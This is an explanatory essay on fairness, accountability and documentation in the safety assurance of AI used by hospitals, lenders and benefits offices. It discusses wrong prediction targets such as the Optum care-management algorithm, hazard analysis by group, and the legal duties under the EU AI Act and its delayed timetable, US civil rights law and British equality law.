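# Fairness, accountability and documentation in the safety assurance of AI in medicine, finance and public services

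## What fairness, accountability and documentation have to do with safety

Hospitals, lenders and public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets care, credit or benefits. *Safety assurance* means giving other people good reason to believe that such a system is acceptably safe. The practice comes from industries where failures can kill people. In 1965, Britain's nuclear industry adopted the *safety case*, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Versions of it have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

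Work on fairness, accountability and documentation developed outside the field of safety, mostly in law, public administration and the study of discrimination. It matters to safety because an AI system's errors rarely affect all groups of people equally, so anyone who says that a system is safe has to be able to say which people it is safe for.

### The basic terms and an invented alert

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, as a wet floor can lead to a broken hip. Safety engineers mostly use *harm* to mean death, serious damage to property and damage to the environment. That definition is too narrow for a lender or a benefits office. A family is also harmed if it loses its income because software wrongly marked its claim as fraudulent.

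*Assurance*, a word borrowed from accountancy, means giving others justified grounds to believe a claim about a system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating the results against a benchmark, and communicating them. The guidance treats safety and fairness as separate principles and recommends assurance for both, so the claim need not be about safety.

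A hypothetical hospital alert system reads patients' records and warns staff when a patient is getting worse. It flags 73% of the patients who become seriously ill and misses the other 27%. In one group of patients, it misses 40% of those who become seriously ill, so an ill patient from that group is nearly one and a half times as likely to go unflagged as the average ill patient.

Both figures are correct. The overall figure is an average weighted by the number of ill patients in each group, so a small group has little effect on it. If a group makes up one in ten of the ill patients, a system can catch 20 percentage points fewer of them and the average will fall by only two points. A hospital that looks only at the average would have no reason to suspect a problem. Meanwhile, its nurses may have learned to rely on the alert and check less often on patients it has not flagged, which is a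 hazard mostly for the group whose illnesses the system misses more often.

The gap between this group and the other patients is a *disparity*, meaning a measured difference between groups in a system's outputs, errors or effects. *Bias* is a systematic error or skew that disadvantages a group. A disparity may or may not be evidence of bias. If the alert flags patients in their eighties more often than patients in their thirties, that disparity is very likely correct, since more of the older patients deteriorate. The 40% is harder to justify this way, because it counts only people who were ill.

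A *protected characteristic* is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on the basis of which the law forbids discrimination. Comparisons usually use groups defined by these traits, but safety is a reason to compare other groups too. If the alert had failed for patients with a rare blood disorder, or for everyone on one ward, discrimination law might have offered them little protection, yet they would have been in the same danger.

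Each sector seeks assurance in its own way. In medicine, regulators review devices before sale using the maker's evidence, and clinical safety staff log what could go wrong in use and what they have done about it. Banks practise model risk management, in which people who did not build a model regularly check that it works for its purpose, mainly to protect the bank from bad decisions. Public bodies rely on impact assessment, which the UK guidance describes as anticipating a system's wider effects on matters such as equality and human rights, and on public auditors, who examine spending and performance afterwards. A thorough team using any of these methods could find the alert's 40%, but only impact assessment covers equality as standard, and assessors usually do it before there are any errors to count.

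### Accountability and the need for records

If someone does find the figure, whether anyone acts on it depends on accountability. The word has come to stand for almost any good quality in an organisation, so Mark Bovens proposes a narrower meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences.

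Scholars disagree about that last element. Some think reporting and debate are enough. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from merely handing over information because it carries the possibility of consequences, even if no one imposes them. The consequences can be informal, and they need not come from the forum. For example, an audit office that exposes waste usually cannot order anyone to stop, but it reports to parliament, which presses the minister, who then presses the agency.

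In the hospital's case the actor is the *deployer*, the body that uses the system on people, and for some questions the *developer*, the body that built it. The forum could be a regulator, a court or the hospital's own board. If the hospital publishes the 73% on its website, it has been open but not yet accountable in Bovens's sense, because no particular body has to examine the figure or can insist on seeing it broken down by group. Consulting patients to inform the decision to buy the alert would not be enough either, because an actor accounts for its conduct after the fact.

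Bovens later distinguished, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, between accountability as a virtue and accountability as a mechanism. A company that calls itself accountable is generally claiming the virtue rather than the mechanism that a patient missed by the alert needs.

Accountability depends on records, because a forum can only question what it can find out. If the developer kept only the overall performance figure, a regulator who asks about one group will get no answer. The regulator also will not be able to tell whether the developer found a gap, found none, or never checked for one. When a system has gone through several versions, the developer's staff cannot replace missing records from memory.

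### Whether fairness belongs to safety

People who work on AI disagree about whether fairness, accountability or documentation should count as *safety*. The plainest argument that they should is that unequal error injures people. A patient whose decline an alert misses can die, and the death is no less a safety failure because such misses are more common in one group. The ordinary definition of a safety case, as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, also supports this view: the case must show that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The patient groups are part of that environment, so an argument that holds only for the average patient does not show that the system is safe there.

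In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make a broader version of the argument. They propose that research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. This definition covers work on bias and privacy as well as work on terrorism and on machines that escape human control. They contrast it with two narrower views, that AI safety concerns catastrophes caused by future systems and that it is a branch of engineering. They argue that both views separate problems that share a cause. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text.

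One objection is that engineering evidence cannot settle what a just distribution is. The hospital could probably catch more ill patients in the group if it made the alert more sensitive for them, but this would cause more false alarms, which take nurses away from other patients. Tests can estimate the number of extra false alarms, but they cannot settle how many are acceptable for each additional ill patient caught, or which patients the nurses should leave. In *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance*, Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple (2025) want to extend assurance from safety to fairness, but even they accept that fairness has no easy technical fix. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves accept that the dispute over whether anyone can measure fairness bears on whether fairness work can count as harm reduction.

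Value judgements don't disqualify fairness from being part of safety, because most of safety depends on them too. Engineers can estimate how often an alert will miss a dying patient, but deciding what rate is acceptable is a value judgement, and setting an acceptable level of risk is an ordinary step in safety engineering. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same point about the most advanced AI, concluding that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

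Part of the objection survives. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues separate a negative duty, to avoid unacceptable bias and discrimination, from a positive duty to advance equity and social justice. The patients the alert missed fall under the negative duty, where safety and fairness require nearly the same evidence. But a lender might predict repayment equally well for two groups and still lend far less to one of them because its members have lower incomes. Counting errors cannot settle whether that is unjust. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues would have developers choose a notion of fairness, justify it for the setting, and write down their reasoning where others can challenge it. That seems right, and it works whether or not anyone calls the result a safety argument.

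The other objection is that if safety covers every harm, the worst ones may get less attention. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, said in a 2023 interview that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter" (quoted in Silva and Oduro, 2026, *Whose Safety?*). The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said the same year that machines displacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

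Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that a wide definition does not demote any kind of work. Work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority, but it would still come first wherever it had the best prospect of reducing harm. They suspect that it often would not come first. Their reply is weaker than it seems, because they compare the narrow definitions with a community that is assumed to rank projects on merit alone, and a definition cannot make people do that. Real institutions have few specialists and many requests for their time, and a narrow remit is a crude but workable way to decide which requests to turn down.

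However, the worry about attention has little force on a hospital ward, where nobody is choosing between work on bias and work on extinction. The severe harm that the safety team exists to prevent is the avoidable death of a patient, and the alert is most likely to fail to prevent one in the group with the 40% figure.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government chose the narrower view in 2025. It had set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study and test advanced AI models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore everything from social harms like bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In the announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government named weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse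 as its concerns and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches how data and AI affect society, told The Independent that the change risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for them (*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that other parts of the department were dealing with bias, through their work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a scheme that supports new ways of tackling discrimination. This is a respectable argument for dividing the work, but a weaker reply to Birtwistle, because helping people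 develop remedies is different from testing the systems already in use.

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, made a different complaint in *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025). It left the merit of preventing bias open to debate, but objected that a remit built around wrongdoers leaves out malfunction, like worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring the aeroplane. That went too far as a description of the Institute, because Kyle's letter also mentions risks that come from the models themselves. But the objection does hold for the word *security*, which suggests an attacker, and the hospital's alert missed patients without anyone attacking it.

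The Institute mainly tests the most advanced general-purpose models before release, so it was never the most likely body to examine a ward alert. The issues it leaves out matter mainly if no other body covers them. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described it as a security research body. They wanted it to support the wider assurance industry, which they said would require a conscious political decision, but they warned against overstretching its technical staff.

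Other bodies have narrowed their scope too. Governments commissioned the first *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the evidence, after a 2023 summit. It covered bias, privacy and copyright. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), covers only risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement a United Nations panel with a broader brief.

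Research on AI safety and research on AI ethics are visibly separate, though the separation is hard to measure. Silva and Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 78% of the ethics papers, but only 11% of the safety papers, mentioned direct harms to society. Some of that gap comes from their definitions, which put work on discrimination under ethics and allowed each paper only one main class. Their figures on growth are more informative. Under the same definitions, safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked for common ground in a smaller set of 3,555 papers. They found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, results that others cannot reproduce and inadequate governance, which are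 largely problems of documentation and accountability.

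## Deciding what to predict and who could be harmed

The hospital bought its alert to find patients who are getting worse, but no hospital database records that directly. The developer has to predict something the records do contain, such as whether staff moved the patient to intensive care. Deterioration and transfer usually go together, but if nobody notices that a patient is deteriorating, the patient stays on the ward and the model is trained on that case as an example of someone who was fine. If staff are slower to notice decline in one group, the alert will tend to be slower for that group too. The 40% miss rate would then probably be an underestimate, since it leaves out the ill patients whom staff never moved.

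*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the *ideal target*, which is what an institution wants to know, from the *actual target*, which is what its model predicts. Some models have the right target but predict it poorly for some people. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen from light passing through the skin, perform poorly in Black patients, probably because their makers relied mostly on data from white patients. In their work with dozens of organisations, Obermeyer and colleagues found it far more common for a model to have the wrong target. This is also harder to detect, because an ordinary accuracy test compares the predictions with the actual target, so a model that predicts the wrong thing well will pass.

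Even a well-chosen record shows only what happened to people under the care they received, but a doctor deciding on treatment wants to know what would happen without it. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes a model of hospital readmission that rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients to intensive care more often, and the better care had lowered their risk. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients could do without intensive care might have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping patients with asthma well.

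### The care-management algorithm

The best-documented case of a wrong prediction target comes from American care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and more attention from nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to choose who gets them. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

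For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues obtained one such algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They also obtained the algorithm's inputs and the patients' later health records, which outside researchers rarely get. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, without race, to predict each patient's medical costs in the coming year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

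At the 97th percentile of the algorithm's score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe illness in Black patients. Yet a given score corresponded to almost the same later cost in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

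The problem came from predicting cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, the hospital's Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than its white patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so the researchers considered other explanations, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, even an accurate prediction of cost would understate how ill Black patients were.

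The study's best-known result is that removing the disparity would raise the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a simulation, the researchers kept replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The figure therefore measures the size of the disparity, not the effect of a new model. However, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents it as what a better target would have achieved.

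Changing the target had a smaller but still large effect. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on the hospital's data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergencies and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The patients chosen by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of the hospital's total costs and 14.8% of its active chronic conditions, compared with 16.5% and 10.5% for those chosen by the total-cost model.

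Optum, the algorithm's maker, repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. They hoped to include the improvement in a later version. Publicly, Optum called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. New York's regulators told the company to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. In early 2023 Wang and colleagues still counted Optum's product among systems in use, but this does not show what it was predicting by then.

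Later practice is mixed. Obermeyer and colleagues went on to study the index that nearly every American emergency department uses to decide who is seen first, which depends partly on how many resources a patient is likely to use. At one medical centre, the index was much better at identifying critical conditions in white patients than in Black patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) proposes a metric for detecting such bias in the data before anyone relies on the finished model. Researchers still build cost models for purposes beyond budgeting. *Predicting high-cost healthcare users*, a 2026 study of Norwegian patients, recommends them for targeting preventive care. The gap between cost and need may be narrower in a publicly funded system, but that would need to be measured.

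*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) claims that the American algorithm would have passed a conventional validity check. That is true of a check on how well the algorithm predicts cost. But a check on whether cost tracks illness equally well in each racial group would have revealed the problem, and it needs only data that many hospitals already have.

### A hazard analysis by group

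A hazard analysis sets out what could go wrong, who would be hurt and how badly. Analysing the hazards for each group separately is most useful before anyone builds or buys a model, while the prediction target is still easy to change. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) likewise propose questions about whether the prediction task is legitimate at all.

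The team starts with a single decision, such as who gets a place in the programme, and writes down the ideal target, the actual target and who chose it. Ragnedda and Ruiu would also record the alternatives the institution considered and what would happen without automation. They argue that an audit that starts after the institution has set an objective may simply certify an unequal policy. The team then lists the groups to compare, starting with those defined by protected characteristics. It might also include rural patients, people who speak another language, and overlapping groups such as older disabled women.

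For each group, the team asks who is hurt by a missed case, a false alarm, a delay, and a correct prediction of the wrong thing. The answers depend heavily on the decision:

| | Care programme | Loan | Benefit fraud check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed case | A very ill patient gets no extra care | A borrower takes on a debt they cannot repay, and the lender loses money | The public pays a false claim |
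| False alarm | A healthier patient takes a place that a sicker one needed | The lender refuses someone who would have repaid | An honest claimant faces an investigation and may lose payments |
| Delay | A patient gets worse while waiting for a place | An applicant loses a house purchase or borrows at a higher rate | A family goes without income while officials check its claim |
| Correct prediction of the wrong thing | Ill patients who have used little care rank too low | Applicants unlike past borrowers get a score with little evidence behind it | People like those investigated before attract more investigations |

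The last step is to rate each entry for severity and exposure. Severity covers how bad the harm could realistically be and whether anyone can undo it. Exposure covers how much of the group faces the harm, how often, and whether its members can go elsewhere. The team should rate exposure as a share of the group, not as a number of people. Otherwise a small group will always get a low rating because it has few members, which is also why it barely affects the hospital's average.

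Choosing the wrong target in the care programme risked harm that was both severe and widespread. Uncontrolled diabetes and high blood pressure shorten lives, and the algorithm applied the same error to every Black patient it scored. The remedy is to predict health, but a count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure of health because it misses conditions that no doctor has diagnosed. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore advise checking a score against several measures of need.

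Lenders have a different problem, known as *selective labels*, which is that the outcome exists only for people whom an earlier decision let through. Wang and colleagues point out that Upstart, an American online lender, has default data only for people who got a loan. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, approves 800 from the first and 200 from the second, and sees 5% of borrowers default in both. Its model looks equally good for each group. But the lender has no outcomes for the 800 people it refused in the second group, and it can infer little about them from the 5% default rate, because its staff picked the 200 who looked safest. Holding back some data for testing does not help, since the test data have the same gap.

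The lender could approve a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off and see how many repay. That would take years, and some of those borrowers would take on debts they could not manage. The severity of a wrong refusal is perhaps moderate if other lenders will consider the applicant, and higher if all lenders use similar data. Exposure is high in the second group, where the lender refuses four people in five.

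When a benefits office trains a model on past fraud findings, the model's predictions partly reflect whom the office chose to investigate. Suppose that 20 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit fraud. The office investigates 500 people at random in the first group and 100 in the second, and detects every fraud among them. Its records will show about ten frauds in the first group and two in the second, so a model trained on the raw records will rate the first group as about five times as risky. Investigators who follow the model will then find more fraud in that group, which will seem to confirm the model's predictions. Obermeyer and colleagues describe a similar distortion when courts use arrests and convictions as a measure of criminality.

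In detecting benefits fraud, the worst error is a false alarm. A family that loses its benefits may be unable to pay for food or rent, and it cannot take its claim to another office. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the authorities wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of fraud. A benefits office can improve its data by investigating a random sample of all claimants, at the same rate in every group. This takes some staff time but shows how common fraud is in each group.

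The highest-rated hazards must then become testable requirements. In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements* (2025), Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues give the example of a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". Nobody could test this, because it does not define fair treatment or financial background. They propose that the requirement specify whom it protects, which characteristics should not affect the decision, which data the system may justifiably use anyway, and which notion of fairness applies.

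### Whether to predict at all

Some hazard analyses will show that no target is acceptable. Wang and colleagues think this is usually true of what they call *predictive optimization*, in which an institution uses machine learning to predict an individual's future and makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. The care programme and the loan fit this definition. The fraud check fits less well because it estimates whether a claim is false now.

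Wang and colleagues searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and examined eight consequential ones for seven flaws. Three are discussed above: wrong targets, data from a different population, and predictions that ignore the effect of the decision itself. A high interest rate, for example, can make a borrower less likely to repay. They list four others: social outcomes are hard to predict, technical fixes cannot remove the disparities between groups, people have no effective way to contest a decision, and people learn to game the score. Since developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient, Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show how their systems avoid the flaws. Their 2023 draft calls such systems "presumptively illegitimate". The abstract of the 2024 journal version makes the narrower claim that they fail on their own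 terms.

The evidence is solid for COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending for American courts, but all seven entries for Velogica, a life insurance score, rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues reasonably blame the gaps partly on companies' secrecy. That secrecy supports their view of who should carry the burden of proof better than it supports their claim that every system has every flaw.

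Defenders of prediction reply that the people it replaces are flawed too. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is inconsistent, costly and biased, but cite an experiment in which people with little or no expertise predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS did. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cautions that the participants received immediate feedback on their predictions, which is unrealistic. Its other findings are mixed. In one study, replacing judges' decisions where they made systematic mistakes gave better results than leaving judges to decide alone. In another, a tool used before trial wrongly flagged more people as likely reoffenders than judges did, and was unnecessarily harsh about cash bail.

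The care-management case gives the defenders some support. Doctors had the final say on who joined the programme, and 19.2% of the people enrolled were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the disparity. Filling the same places by predicted illness would have produced 29.2%. The disparity was also measurable because one algorithm scored everyone the same way. In an experiment, changing what the algorithm predicted removed most of the disparity, which is far easier than retraining thousands of doctors.

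This is enough reason to reject a blanket ban, but the fact that people make mistakes doesn't mean that a particular model makes fewer. A developer who claims an improvement should have to demonstrate it against current practice, for each group, using the best available measure of the ideal target. The benefits office cannot do that until it has checked a random sample of claims, and until then it should not stop anyone's payments on the basis of a score.

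Wang and colleagues suggest alternatives to both a model and an official's judgement, such as using simple published categories, adding places to reduce rationing, or holding a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. They accept that a lottery would be wrong for bail. For loan applicants just below the cut-off, it would also supply the missing repayment data.

The hospital's alert is easier to defend than most of these systems because it brings a nurse to the bedside and takes little away from the patient, but it still needs evidence. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. In a later independent evaluation across 38,455 hospital stays, the model caught a third of the cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*,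 a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning.

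## Finding the legal duties in medicine, finance and public services

The hospital's location largely determines whether anyone can make it produce that evidence. The same alert, with its 40% miss rate in one group, falls under an equality duty in Britain, a discrimination rule in the United States and, in Europe, a law whose main requirements have not yet taken effect.

Identifying the legal duties requires five facts about the system: where the people it affects live, which decision it informs, whether a public body uses it, who developed and who deployed it, and when the developer first sold that design. The next step is to check the current official text of each law that might apply, because summaries go out of date. A widely repeated reading of the European timetable would put the deadline for some public bodies 32 months too late.

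It also helps to separate binding rules from advisory documents. Statutes, regulations and court rulings are binding. In guidance, a regulator explains how it reads the law, but a court can disagree. Technical standards are usually voluntary, though following one can make compliance much easier to prove. The table lists only binding rules, including those that do not apply yet.

| Place and sector | Duty | Who bears it | Date | Main enforcer |
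|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, all three sectors | No racial discrimination, direct or indirect | Service providers and public bodies | In force | National courts and equality bodies |
| EU, medicine | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in medical devices | Developer, with some duties on the hospital | 2 August 2028 | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU, finance | AI Act duties for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance | Developer; lender or insurer | 2 December 2027 | Usually national financial supervisors |
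| EU, public services | AI Act duties for decisions on benefits and public healthcare | Developer; public body | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2030 for systems already on the market | National market surveillance authorities |
| US, medicine | Section 1557: find and reduce discrimination risks in patient care tools | Hospitals and others that receive federal health funds | 1 May 2025 | Health department's Office for Civil Rights |
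| US, lending | Equal Credit Opportunity Act, without disparate impact since 21 July 2026 | Lenders | In force | Federal financial regulators; courts |
| US, housing | Fair Housing Act, including disparate impact | Landlords and mortgage lenders | In force | Housing department; courts |
| US, federal agencies | Safeguards for "high-impact" AI | Federal agencies | April 2026 | The agencies themselves and the White House budget office |
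| Britain, public bodies | Public sector equality duty | Public bodies, including state hospitals | In force | Courts; Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Britain, lending | Equality Act ban on direct and indirect discrimination | Lenders | In force | Courts |

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, which the European Union (EU) adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is to be a product, or a safety component of one, that product law requires an outside body to assess before sale. *High-risk AI systems*, published by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives the Medical Devices Regulation as an example of such a law. The hospital's alert would probably qualify this way, because software that informs treatment decisions usually counts as a medical device.

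The other way is through the list of sensitive uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list includes deciding who is eligible for public benefits or healthcare, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and triaging emergency patients.

Small differences in purpose can move a system on or off this list. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, leaves out a system that identifies people who need preventive care, provided nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude them. It includes one that allocates limited hours of home care. A system like the American care-management algorithm would therefore almost certainly be high-risk if a European public health service used it to ration places. The list treats fraud detection differently in public services and finance. Flagging a benefits claim for investigation is high-risk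 because it can delay or stop the payments, but the credit-scoring entry exempts AI that detects financial fraud.

These examples are only guidance. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification are not binding either, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say, as datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

Most of the duties fall on the developer, which the Act calls the *provider*. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces them from the amended law. For the alert they would work roughly as follows:

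- **Risk management.** The developer identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and repeats the process throughout the system's life.
- **Data governance.** It checks that the data suit the purpose and represent the patients well enough, and it looks for biases that could endanger people or lead to unlawful discrimination.
- **Documentation and logs.** It writes a technical file that lets authorities assess compliance, and designs the alert to record events automatically.
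- **Instructions.** It tells the hospital what the alert is for and how accurate it is, including, "when appropriate", how it performs for specific groups.
- **Human oversight, accuracy and security.** It designs the alert so that staff can understand and override it, and so that it performs consistently and resists tampering.

The duty to give instructions comes closest to requiring the developer to report the 40% figure. A developer would struggle to argue that reporting performance by group was not appropriate if its own risk management had identified unequal error as a hazard. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a developer could measure the disparity, disclose it and argue that the remaining risk was acceptable. The authority would then decide whether it agreed.

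Deployers have fewer duties. Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* requires them to take measures to use a system according to its instructions and to assign competent people to oversee it. Some must also complete a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before using the system. The assessment describes how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm those groups could suffer, and what the deployer will do if it occurs. The European Commission's *Article 27* applies this duty to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance pricing.

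The assessment is required only for systems on the list of sensitive uses, which leaves a surprising gap in medicine. A hospital would not need one for an alert that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. It could rely on the manufacturer's analysis, done before the hospital began using the alert, whereas a benefits office or a bank would have to write down which groups its system could hurt.

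The 2026 amendments made the assessment easier to complete. Deployers can reuse relevant parts of any data protection assessment they have already done, and the EU's AI Office must provide a template questionnaire, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Another amendment allows developers and deployers to process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

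### When the EU duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in products. Nine days before the first date, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Credit assessment therefore falls under the 2027 date and medical devices under the 2028 date, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) sets out.

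The duties on medical devices could still shrink. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where developers need not follow parts of the AI Act because product law already protects people at least as well. The developer of a ward alert therefore cannot yet know exactly what duties it will have in 2028.

A third date, 2 August 2030, has caused confusion. The law firm Cooley presents it as a new, extended deadline for all high-risk systems intended for public authorities. On that reading, a benefits office could introduce a new fraud model in 2028 and have two years to comply.

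The 2 August 2030 deadline applies only to old systems, so a new benefits system put on the market after 2 December 2027 must comply from the start. The 2030 date appears in Article 111(2), which covers systems put on the market before the high-risk duties start. It exempts those systems unless their design changes significantly, but adds that, "in any case", the developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by that date. *Recital 177*, part of the Act's official explanation of its purposes, describes this as an exception to the exemption, made to protect public accountability.

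The date was already in the 2024 text that Springlex reproduces, so the Omnibus did not introduce it. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirm that the date applies to systems already on the market, but wrongly give the deadline as 31 December 2030 and still use the old cut-off of August 2026.

"Already on the market" covers more than systems already in use. The European Union explains in the Omnibus that the exemption applies to a type and model, so a developer that lawfully sold one copy before the cut-off can go on selling identical copies afterwards. A benefits office could buy its first copy in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. A private lender using an old design has no deadline.

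The exemption also gives developers a reason to make the smallest repair they can. Suppose the developer of the alert discovers the 40% miss rate in 2029 and wants to retrain the model. If the change counts as significant, the developer has to meet every high-risk requirement, including a new assessment of the product. If it leaves the model alone, it may have no duties under the Act until 2030, or none at all if its customers are private hospitals. Device law would still require it to deal with known dangers.

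### Why the EU delayed

The main argument for the delay was that developers lacked the technical standards they needed. The AI Act states its requirements broadly, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn them into detailed specifications. A developer who follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has formally recognised, is presumed to have met the matching requirement. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* calls standards voluntary but decisive for legal certainty, since they set out what companies should do and what authorities should check.

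The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), updated that month. Several countries were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the law. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs without justification. Banks welcomed the extra time, as Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*.

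The argument is fair for medical devices, where an outside body has to certify the product and needs a standard to certify it against. It is weaker for a bank or a benefits office, because the Act does not prevent a developer from measuring errors by group without a standard, and a deployer can carry out an impact assessment without one.

Opponents want the law enforced in full, and civil society groups were still pressing EU leaders for this in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The exemption for old systems gives them a stronger argument than the delay alone. Under the 2024 Act, it covered systems sold before 2 August 2026. The Omnibus moved that cut-off along with the start dates, so a credit-scoring model first sold in 2027 can now avoid the duties for as long as its design stays substantially the same. This reduces protection for applicants scored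 by that model, although the European Union says that its changes do not reduce the level of protection.

Waiting for standards also gives more influence to the people who write them, who will in effect decide how much testing for bias is enough. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in how the standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

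Existing law applies in the meantime. Since 2000, an EU directive has banned racial discrimination in healthcare, social benefits and services. The ban covers *indirect discrimination*, where a neutral rule puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good reason. Someone harmed by an algorithm can use the directive, but they have to discover the disparity first, and the Omnibus postponed the requirements for records that would reveal it.

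### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on AI in these sectors, so most duties come from older civil rights law. Much of the recent dispute is about *disparate impact*, which is harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, whether or not anyone intended the harm. The care-management algorithm is a clear example.

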